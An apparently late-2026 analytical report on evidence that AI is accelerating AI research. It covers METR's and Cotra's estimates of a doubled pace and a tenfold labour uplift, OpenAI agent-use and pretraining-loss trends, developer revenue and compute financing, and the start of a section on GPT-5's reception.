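| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| AECI, METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
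| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

The 95% interval covers only the error in each model's score. Brinsa reports that the range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. This is an example of Lewis's objection that acceleration on a scale with no natural unit depends partly on how one constructs the scale.

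The figure of 1.4 also fits poorly with the main estimate. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Anthropic may also have progressed slowly before late 2025, in which case some of its later gains were catching up. Across all developers, the best public models gained ECI points no faster over the past year than over the year before. That comparison leaves out unreleased models, but it casts doubt on the idea that the whole industry has doubled its pace.

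METR guessed that AI accounted for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. If the pace has exactly doubled, an 80% share means that progress without AI's help would be 1.2 times the old rate. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. So far AI mostly helps people do research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

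Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't check that finding either.

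There are some reasons to trust METR's judgment. It kept control of its conclusions and disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. The finding also went against expectations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. People who change their view after seeing confidential evidence are more credible than people who find what they predicted. However, METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions.

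Anthropic's own public estimate was slightly lower. In an August report, it said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version of that report that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The estimates are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, but the difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where its pace of research has doubled, plausibly because of AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

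### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast, because progress doesn't depend on their labour alone. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster they would have to be. She did not take part in METR's assessment or see the unredacted report.

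Her result is a labour uplift, meaning how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they do with it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that with a fourfold uplift, the company would be as well off if its technical staff had no AI but did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Cotra stresses that this is worth more than having four or ten times as many staff, because large teams lose time to coordination.

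She starts by treating capability as training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to supply all of the extra growth. Let s be the share of earlier growth that came from algorithms. To double the total, algorithmic progress has to speed up by a factor of:

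(1 + s) / s

The factor is 3 if algorithms accounted for half of the earlier growth and 2.5 if they accounted for two-thirds. Cotra gives 2.5 to 3 as a reasonable range, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain. If AI accounted for 80% of the extra growth, as METR guesses, the two factors fall to 2.6 and 2.2, still within her wider range. The calculation also assumes that a point on AECI always corresponds to the same proportional gain in this combined measure of compute and algorithms.

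Her next step concerns what researchers need to discover better algorithms. Besides their own labour, they need computing power to test ideas. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs, and assumes that both matter about equally:

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If AI has not changed the growth in computing power for experiments, labour has to rise fourfold to double the pace and ninefold to triple it, which gives her range of 4 to 9. This range depends on weighting labour and computing power equally. If labour counted for two-thirds and computing power for one-third, the range would be 2.8 to 5.2, and with the weights reversed it would be 8 to 27.

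Finally, Cotra accounts for ideas getting harder to find, so that each improvement in algorithms takes more work than the last. At the old pace, hiring and growth in computing power made up for this, but at a faster pace researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, while hiring continues at about the old rate. AI therefore has to help more and more to maintain the faster pace.

Cotra estimates today's uplift at about 10 but calls the figure very uncertain. An invented example shows how the uplift could get that high. Suppose a year of progress at the old pace makes the next improvement 40% harder. After six months at 2.5 times that pace, researchers have made fifteen months' worth of progress instead of six, and the extra nine months have made the next improvement about 29% harder. Labour is only half of the input, so it has to rise by the square of 1.29, or about 1.66, to make up for this.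 The uplift needed at the start was 2.5 squared, or 6.25, so the uplift needed after six months is about 10. After a full year at the faster pace, it would be about 17.

Most of that uncertainty comes from the doubling itself. The next table applies her first two steps to other values in METR's range, assuming that algorithms supplied half of the earlier growth and that AI caused all of the acceleration:

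| Overall pace | Pace of algorithmic progress | Labour uplift, before ideas get harder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

The top of METR's stated range for the overall pace is little more than twice the bottom, but the top of the range for the uplift is almost ten times the bottom. A tenfold uplift therefore follows from the doubling and is not separate evidence for it.

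Cotra notes that her figure agrees surprisingly well with reports from Anthropic staff, who put their own speed-up at about 12 times, but the agreement is weak evidence for her figure. Brinsa explains that the 12 comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. People estimating their own speed-up may also count work they would never have done without AI. A researcher who makes ten charts in the time one used to take is ten times faster at making charts, but if one chart was enough, the other nine add little to the research.

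Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, used a less subjective starting point, Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as before AI. Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this implied a more than twofold uplift from coding agents alone. His figure is from July, so it is consistent with either a tenfold uplift in the autumn or only a three- or fourfold one. Redwood Research had considered even a fourfold uplift very unlikely when Anthropic's new Mythos model prompted that claim.

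### A jump with Claude Mythos

Anthropic's models may have made one large jump without a comparable change in their steady rate of improvement. Claude Mythos Preview was much stronger than the Opus models around it. If moving to a new model family gave Anthropic a one-time gain, a straight line fitted through the scores before and after the move would be steeper even if progress within each family had not sped up.

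Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone fit this account, with a jump at Mythos but the same pace of improvement before and after it. The unreleased models in METR's data don't fit it, because they continue to improve faster than the old trend. Including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

A jump and a faster trend can also occur together. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, and found that it matched the data quite well. Allowing ten weeks for researchers to start benefiting from Mythos raised the slope to 1.69 times the earlier one. In Cotra's first two steps, a pace of 1.63 gives an uplift of about 5 instead of 9. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. There are too few models to distinguish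 this from a steady 1.9, but a rate that is still rising would bring the dates closer than a constant one.

The acceleration could also be lasting and have little to do with AI's help. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. That change in training is enough to explain the speedup, which was about as large as the one METR found at Anthropic. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so the acceleration it found is in addition to the 2024 one.

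dprkay lists other candidates for 2026, including more researchers, more spending on AI per researcher and a larger share of training compute for reinforcement learning. That share may already be too high to double again. These causes would eventually run out, while AI's help could keep growing, so the attribution matters more for 2028 than the exact pace in 2026. One Anthropic researcher told METR that their favoured interpretation was a factor other than AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was.

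### Faster automation and a self-sustaining acceleration

Cotra argues that the speed-up could compound, as better AI makes researchers faster and they in turn build better AI. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) finds METR's report strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than people expected. He finds it moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating, without any more computing power, until AI far surpassed people.

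The difference depends on how much further improvement each improvement produces. Suppose a gain in capability makes researchers productive enough to add a second gain 60% as large, which leads to a third 60% as large as the second, and so on. The total would level off at 2.5 times the original gain. If each gain instead led to another 110% as large, progress would accelerate until something else limited it.

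Davidson divides the loop into three stages and asks what METR's findings imply about each:

| Stage | Davidson's view after METR's report |
|---|---|
| Better AI supplies more research labour | Much stronger than he had thought |
| More labour produces more total research effort | Stronger, but computing power could still limit it |
| More research effort produces better AI | A little stronger |

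Computing power for experiments matters most in the middle stage. A project might take ten days, five for the researchers' own work and five waiting for experiments. If AI makes the researchers ten times faster, the project takes five and a half days. The experiments still take five days however fast the researchers become, so the pace can't more than double. Cotra's formula has no such ceiling, and in it a tenfold increase in labour makes algorithmic progress about 3.2 times faster.

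Davidson argues that the observed speed-up already rules out the strictest version of this limit, in which progress can go no faster than the scarcer input allows, because progress has accelerated while computing power has not. The argument is sound if METR is right that AI's labour caused most of the acceleration, but outsiders can't check that part of its report. Either way, a looser limit remains possible. If experiments took up only two of the ten days, the ceiling would be a fivefold speed-up, and nobody would have reached it yet.

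He also says that some better algorithms may work only in larger training runs. If so, researchers would have to wait for bigger computers to use these algorithms, however quickly they devised them. METR found no foreseeable bottleneck, which is evidence against this, though not conclusive.

In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power used for one kind of Astra training fell by a further 59% in a week. OpenAI reported that about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. Researchers evidently had other uses ready for it, as one would expect if experiments compete for scarce computing power.

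Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster, even without a self-sustaining loop. AGI could therefore arrive before a developer's predicted date even if progress doesn't keep accelerating after that initial speedup.

### Agent use at OpenAI and METR's controlled pilot

OpenAI's figures mostly measure activity. At the start of 2026, its median researcher, ranked by agent use, used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the 90th percentile was above $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports, citing OpenAI's November update, that top researchers now use up to $23,000 worth a day. The threefold ratio of agent work to human work that OpenAI reported in September is also recent. Before June, agents still ran for fewer total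 hours than the research staff worked.

These figures measure OpenAI's research inputs. The number of experiments is closer to a measure of output, and in August the number per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI cautions that its computing power had also grown significantly, which would allow more experiments without any help from AI. The experiments may also be less carefully chosen, since researchers have less reason to discard a weak idea when testing it takes an afternoon instead of two days.

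Another sign that agents help is that researchers ask each other fewer technical questions. Posts in one of OpenAI's main internal support channels declined, and the company knows of no other staffed channel that received those questions instead. Fewer people came to the sessions several teams held to help with failing experiments, and one team stopped holding them. This is credible evidence that agents remove a real delay, but it doesn't show how much faster the models improve. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

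In its November update, OpenAI grouped its evidence into inputs, process and outputs. The outputs are lines of code changed, research experiments and an internal version of the ECI. Only the ECI measures the models that the research produces, and a company can double its code and experiments without its models improving any faster.

A randomised trial can isolate AI's effect better than company records can, but such trials have become difficult to run. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that METR's first trial, using data from February to June 2025, found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20%. METR began a second trial that August, but more and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to do some of the work without AI. If those who benefit most are the most likely to refuse,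 the trial underestimates the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

METR then tried a design in which all participants use AI but are randomly assigned a model. In the pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

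METR's pilot is direct evidence that a newer model makes people faster at a piece of AI research, and it doesn't rely on their own impressions. It compared the newer model with an older one, so the speedup over having no AI could be much larger. Four successive improvements of the same size would multiply to a speedup of about ten times. But METR tested only one task, with a result that a computer can measure immediately. The pilot left out deciding which script is worth speeding up, which researchers also have to do. METR published it as an unpolished note with less review than its main research.

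Speeding up researchers is still far from replacing them. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen reports that early evidence from Epoch AI's InnovationEval suggests AI can't yet automate AI R&D.

### Why OpenAI's pretraining loss broke its trend

In November OpenAI published another measure, which changed much more abruptly in 2026. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The pretraining loss measures how poorly the model then predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. OpenAI reports the loss as log-perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among at each step.

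OpenAI has shared perplexity figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text from its own codebase. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said that the figures give competitors a clearer view of the company's position, but that shared safety measures were more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the figures. On these lines, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

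Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. The new slope also covers less than a year, so a few models determine it. Even a fourfold change would be large, and one would expect it to show up in what the models can do, but neither the ECI nor the METR Capability Index (MCI), which Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November, shows a break when the slope changed.

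Pretraining loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that 22-point gain came from reinforcement learning, and the gain is larger than the 16-point difference between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

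That example shows how capability can rise while loss stays flat. OpenAI had the opposite pattern in 2026, when loss fell much faster but capability stayed on trend. In a December 5 note summarized by Techkoll, METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as a long chain of reasoning before an answer. Both indices let models vary how much output they produce, so a model can score well because its pretraining is strong or because it uses additional output well. OpenAI's models may have differed in the balance between the two.

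Suppose an index rises 15 points a year, with 3 points from better pretraining and 12 from better use of output. If pretraining adds 12 points the next year and better use of output adds only 3, the index still rises by 15, even though pretraining's contribution has quadrupled. If both sources later improved quickly at the same time, the index would rise faster.

METR presents this only as a hypothesis. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, so a simpler possibility is that the newer models improved more on that kind of text than on others. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, but the two companies use different data, so their curves are not directly comparable. Researchers could test METR's explanation by giving every model the same small output limit. If the explanation is right, scores under that limit should have begun to rise faster in early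 2026, even though the ordinary indices did not.

Neither explanation requires AI to have done the research behind the faster pretraining gains. Pachocki expects a similar burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, and Lorica reports that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to them.

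## Revenue growth and the computing power it pays for

AI progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power, and OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly pay for the computing power with what customers spend on their models. Revenue is relevant to the developers' dates because it helps buy the chips for the next models. It also gives some indication of what AI can do, since customers pay for what they find useful.

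### Annualized revenue since 2023

AI companies usually report annualized revenue, or run rate, which is typically the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12 (Willison, 2026). Other reported figures are a quarter's revenue multiplied by four, which is lower when revenue is rising. For example, The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* implies annualized revenue of $40 billion, while EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) implies a run rate of about $50 billion at the end of that quarter.

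| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1 billion | – | – |
| January 2024 | – | $87 million | $2.1 billion |
| Start of 2025 | $5 billion | $1 billion | $6.5 billion |
| July–August 2025 | $13 billion | $5 billion | $18 billion |
| Start of 2026 | – | $9 billion | $30 billion |
| End of March 2026 | – | – | $55 billion |
| July–August 2026 | over $40 billion | $65 billion | $105 billion |
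| Third quarter of 2026, times four | $40 billion | $68 billion | $108 billion |
| End of November 2026 | $50 billion | – | – |

Most of the combined figures come from *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). The early Anthropic figures come from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, and the 2025 figures for each company come from Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub*. The rows don't always add up exactly because their figures come from different reports. Epoch AI warns in *AI Companies*, the database behind much of this work, that no single figure is completely reliable.

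The two companies' combined revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew 3.5-fold in roughly the first eight months of 2026. It passed $100 billion by July, according to the writer Benjamin Todd's count in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). You and Bye note that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely grow by even 100% a year.

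The most reliable figures are in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing that US companies make before they first sell shares to the public. Anthropic is more legally liable for what it states there than for a run rate it gives a journalist. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion. The loss is a poor guide to the business because, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it arose when Anthropic's rising share price forced the company to revalue notes that convert into shares.

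An amended filing in November added third-quarter results, which showed that Anthropic's growth had slowed markedly. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue rose 47% to $17 billion, after rising 144% the quarter before. The increase in dollars also shrank, from $6.9 billion to $5.4 billion.

Growth within the quarter may have been slower still. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) reports a run rate above $65 billion, which Anthropic had reached by the end of July, according to You and Bye. If that figure was July's revenue times 12, Anthropic earned about $5.4 billion in July and averaged $5.8 billion a month in August and September, so its revenue grew 4% to 5% a month, or about 1.7-fold a year. The estimate is rough, because Anthropic may calculate its run rate differently from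 the revenue in its filing.

OpenAI's revenue jumped nearly 50% in the third quarter and then stalled. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's run rate was the same at the end of November as two months earlier, and that the company was nearly 20% below its internal projections for the quarter.

A few slow months don't establish a new trend. Epoch AI's *Anthropic could surpass OpenAI* noted an earlier apparent slowdown, from tenfold growth a year to sevenfold. It also reported that both companies expected slower growth in 2026 than their trend lines implied. Anthropic then more than tripled its revenue run rate in one quarter. Mowshowitz expects its growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

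The two companies' figures are also not strictly comparable. When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share. If the customer pays $100 and the cloud provider keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 and OpenAI records $80. This difference inflates Anthropic's lead, but it hardly affects either company's growth rate as long as the share of sales through cloud providers stays about the same.

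### Revenue as a sign of capability

Customer spending is a useful check on benchmarks because customers have no reason to pay for a high test score. But revenue also depends on price, how many people have adopted the product, and how much computing power the company has available to sell.

Prices have fallen steeply. Epoch AI has estimated that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Revenue can therefore grow only if customers use far more AI or move to better models. But price cuts explain little of Anthropic's recent slowdown. According to the filing, lower prices and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%, still far below 144%.

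Adoption can raise revenue for years after a model becomes useful. OpenAI earned $28 million in 2022, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised that to an annualized $1 billion in 2023. You and Bye suggest that the surge in 2026 may have a similar cause. Coding agents crossed a threshold of usefulness around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and customers have been adopting them since. If so, growth will slow once most programmers have an agent, unless AI crosses another threshold, such as handling large projects or most office work. You and Bye think revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving.

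Revenue understates demand when a company has to turn customers away. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry was not buying enough computing power to meet demand, even though the largest cloud companies' capital spending was expected to reach nearly $700 billion that year.

Resale also inflates revenue totals for the whole industry. If a start-up charges $100 for a coding tool and pays Anthropic $70 for the model inside it, the two companies report $170 in revenue, although customers spent only $100. An estimate by Exponential View, which You and Bye cite, removes this double counting and puts revenue for generative AI as a whole at about $175 billion a year in June 2026. The developers also pass on some of their revenue. OpenAI owes Microsoft 20% of its revenue through 2030, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*.

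Chinese companies' revenue suggests that earnings depend only loosely on capability. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Yet Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the best open-weight model (one anyone can download and run), from the Chinese company Z.ai, was only six to seven months behind the leaders in cyber capabilities. Seven months before August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were earning almost 30% of what they earned in August. If revenue depended on capability alone, the Chinese firms' share of the two companies' current revenue would be closer to 30% than 10%. Cybersecurity is only one field, and giving a model away reduces what its maker can charge, but price and market position evidently matter a great deal.

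Revenue growth and capability growth also diverged at Anthropic in the third quarter. METR estimates that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, while its revenue growth fell by two-thirds. Mowshowitz attributes the weak quarter to problems with data retention on Fable, customers' dislike of several Opus models, competition from GPT-6 Astra, and possibly a seasonal effect. These would explain why customers chose another supplier, but they have little to do with how close anyone is to AGI.

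### What programmers produce with the AI they buy

Coding agents drove much of the growth in 2026, so studies of programmers are the best test of whether spending on AI produces something of value. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

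The result is impressive, but the order to double output makes it hard to interpret. A developer under such an order can split one change into two, or submit small improvements that nobody would have bothered with before. The steady share of reversals suggests that the additional changes weren't unusually faulty, but they may still not have been worth making, since a harmless change that adds nothing doesn't need to be reversed.

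Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied AI's effect on finished software. In a September 2026 article on their work, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, MIT Sloan reported that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. If both increases applied to the same developers, each release now involves a little over twice as much coding activity as before (2.8 divided by 1.3).

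One explanation is that people still have to decide what to build, review the changes and test the product. These steps limit the gain from faster coding, just as waiting for experiments limits how much AI can speed up research. Each release may also contain more than before, which a count of releases would miss. Better products should eventually attract more downloads, but downloads are hard to increase because users have limited time for new software, however good it is.

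Given both studies, revenue growth is much weaker evidence about AGI than it first appears. Developers charge for coding agents largely by use, so their revenue follows the 180% more closely than the 30%. The extra activity may be worth paying for if it saves customers' programmers time, but a company whose AI bill has tripled doesn't necessarily have software that is three times better.

### From revenue to chips

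Revenue matters here because it pays for computing power, whatever customers do with the product. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The third-quarter spending was more than half of Anthropic's revenue for the quarter. Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold.

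OpenAI relies more on investors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's 2026 commitments for computing power alone at about $50 billion, while its third-quarter revenue amounts to an annual rate of $40 billion. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports the Wall Street Journal's judgment that the company "remains far off from profitability".

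Developers can also borrow against revenue they haven't yet earned. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic did this. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, the company announced a $50 billion infrastructure investment. Investors committed $34.5 billion in loans to a separate company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the loans. The chip company Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders without that protection, who also get repaid last, charged 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%. Another $15.2 billion in loans is paying for data centres, with similar support from Google.

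Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth in computing power. An earlier LessWrong post, *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, found it plausible that developers would hit serious economic limits before July 2033, when Metaculus forecasters then expected AGI. Anthropic's share offering raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That money and the company's loans make it less likely that finance will limit growth in the next year or two. It still could, because lenders and shareholders expect the revenue to arrive.

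Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The contracts are long-term and Anthropic won't have to pay the full amount at once, but it has in effect bet that its revenue will keep growing quickly. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, and as a warning that the company will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

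The money also takes time to have an effect. The equipment company is installing Anthropic's leased chips in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, and researchers then have to train models on them. Rapid revenue growth in 2027 will mostly help models released in 2028 or later.

### How slower chip growth would affect capability

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

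The leading developers need more than this. The computing power used to train the best language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to another estimate by Epoch AI. Developers can outpace the supply of chips for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that they have room to do so, and that OpenAI's computing power has recently grown about fourfold a year. But if OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's AI computing power, and theirs grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.6-fold, they would need all of it in less than four years, or in about two if they started from 40%. Before then, they would have to slow to the pace of chip production or get chip makers to speed up. Faster chip production would be difficult to achieve, because AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

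Cotra's model of progress gives a rough estimate of the effect. If growth in training compute slowed from fivefold a year (2.3 doublings) to 2.5-fold (1.3 doublings), and algorithms had supplied half of all progress and didn't slow, AI would improve about a fifth more slowly. METR's doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to about 4.6 months. If algorithmic progress slowed in the same proportion, because researchers had less additional computing power for experiments, the doubling time would be about 6.3 months, which is still shorter than the seven months METR found in March 2025.

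Chip growth slowed after 2023, but time horizons have since grown faster. Developers took a larger share of the chips, moved to reinforcement learning, and may have had help from AI itself. The first two changes can't continue indefinitely, so capability growth could still slow several years after chip growth did.

Epoch AI reports that capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity rose 2.6-fold, largely because newer chips are better suited to running agents. Epoch expects this pace to slow. The growth matters because Amodei's definition of powerful AI calls for millions of copies. Epoch estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents based on leading models at once. A company with a tenth of those chips could run 3 to 17 million, so the number of copies is unlikely to be the hardest part of the definition to meet. The definition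 also requires the copies to work at 10 to 100 times human speed, which having enough chips does not guarantee.

### Carrying the growth forward to 2030

You and Bye calculate that if the industry's revenue kept tripling every year, it would equal the size of the world economy in about six years. They call the extrapolation very naive, but it sets an upper limit on how long such growth could last.

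The table extends it to smaller totals, starting from the two companies' $105 billion in August 2026. It uses round figures of $1.4 trillion for yearly spending on software and $120 trillion for world output. The $20 trillion total for computer-based wages is much less certain, because it assumes that workers receive about half of world output and that a third of their pay is for work done on computers.

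| Revenue growth per year | Passes software spending | Passes wages for computer-based work | Passes world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5-fold (pace of early 2026) | Late 2027 | Early 2029 | Early 2030 |
| 3-fold | End of 2028 | Mid-2031 | Early 2033 |
| 2-fold | Spring 2030 | 2034 | 2036 |

Revenue can't keep growing at the pace of early 2026 until 2030. It could in principle triple each year, which would bring it to about $13 trillion by the end of 2030, a tenth of world output. But it would pass all spending on software around the end of 2028, and customers would then have to pay for AI mostly with money they now spend on wages, or with new income that AI creates for them.

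Revenue may stop tripling well before AI does all the work it could, because AI is cheaper than people. If AI did every computer-based job for a quarter of the present wage, developers would earn $5 trillion, not the $20 trillion those jobs pay now. If revenue kept tripling, it would reach $5 trillion in early 2030. Competition could push prices lower still. Slower revenue growth could therefore mean that AI had stopped improving or that it had become very cheap, and we couldn't tell which from revenue alone.

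Investors haven't assumed that revenue will keep tripling. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) calculated that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. To reach that range from its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue would need to grow only 1.5- to 1.6-fold a year, slightly slower than its estimated pace in August and September.

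None of the developers' dates needs revenue to triple every year until 2030, and the earliest ones hardly depend on further growth. At the end of September, before its share offering, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. With the $81.3 billion the offering raised, it could pay for about 19 months of computing power without any revenue, even if its spending on computing power kept growing fourfold a year. Those 19 months would end in the spring of 2028, near the end of the window Amodei gave in June. Legg's forecast of a 65% chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 depends even less on new revenue, because developers will train any model released by then largely on chips they have already ordered.

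OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is the most exposed to a funding shortfall. The company spends more on computing power than it earns, and its revenue has stalled below its own projections. It needs revenue to start growing again, though not to triple, or investors to keep covering the difference for another sixteen months.

Hassabis's range, late 2028 to late 2029, leaves more time for a shortage of money to matter, but Google can draw on income from its other businesses, though that is limited too. Epoch AI found in June that capital spending by Google's parent, Alphabet, and four other large technology companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow or use savings to keep expanding at the same pace, and lenders would want to see AI revenue growing, even if it doesn't triple.

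## How GPT-5 and later releases were received and how forecasts moved

Investors and officials who never look at benchmarks often judge AI's pace by how impressive the newest model seems in its first week. OpenAI's release of GPT-5 on August 7, 2025 is a good test of how reliable those first impressions are. Much of the press concluded that progress was stalling, and more than a year of measurements is now available to check that conclusion.

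### What OpenAI promised and what users found

People had been waiting for GPT-5 since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* recounts that the Wall Street Journal reported a delay in December 2024, and that Altman postponed the model again in April 2025 and released o3 and o4-mini instead. Meanwhile, he kept raising expectations. Storyboard18 reported that he told a podcast GPT-5 had answered a question he couldn't, which left him feeling "useless relative to the AI". After he posted about the Death Star from *Star Wars*, one user wrote that "everyone shifted expectations", according to *GPT-5 failed the hype test*. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI called the model "much smarter across the board" at the launch, and that Altman compared it to "a PhD-level expert in any topic".

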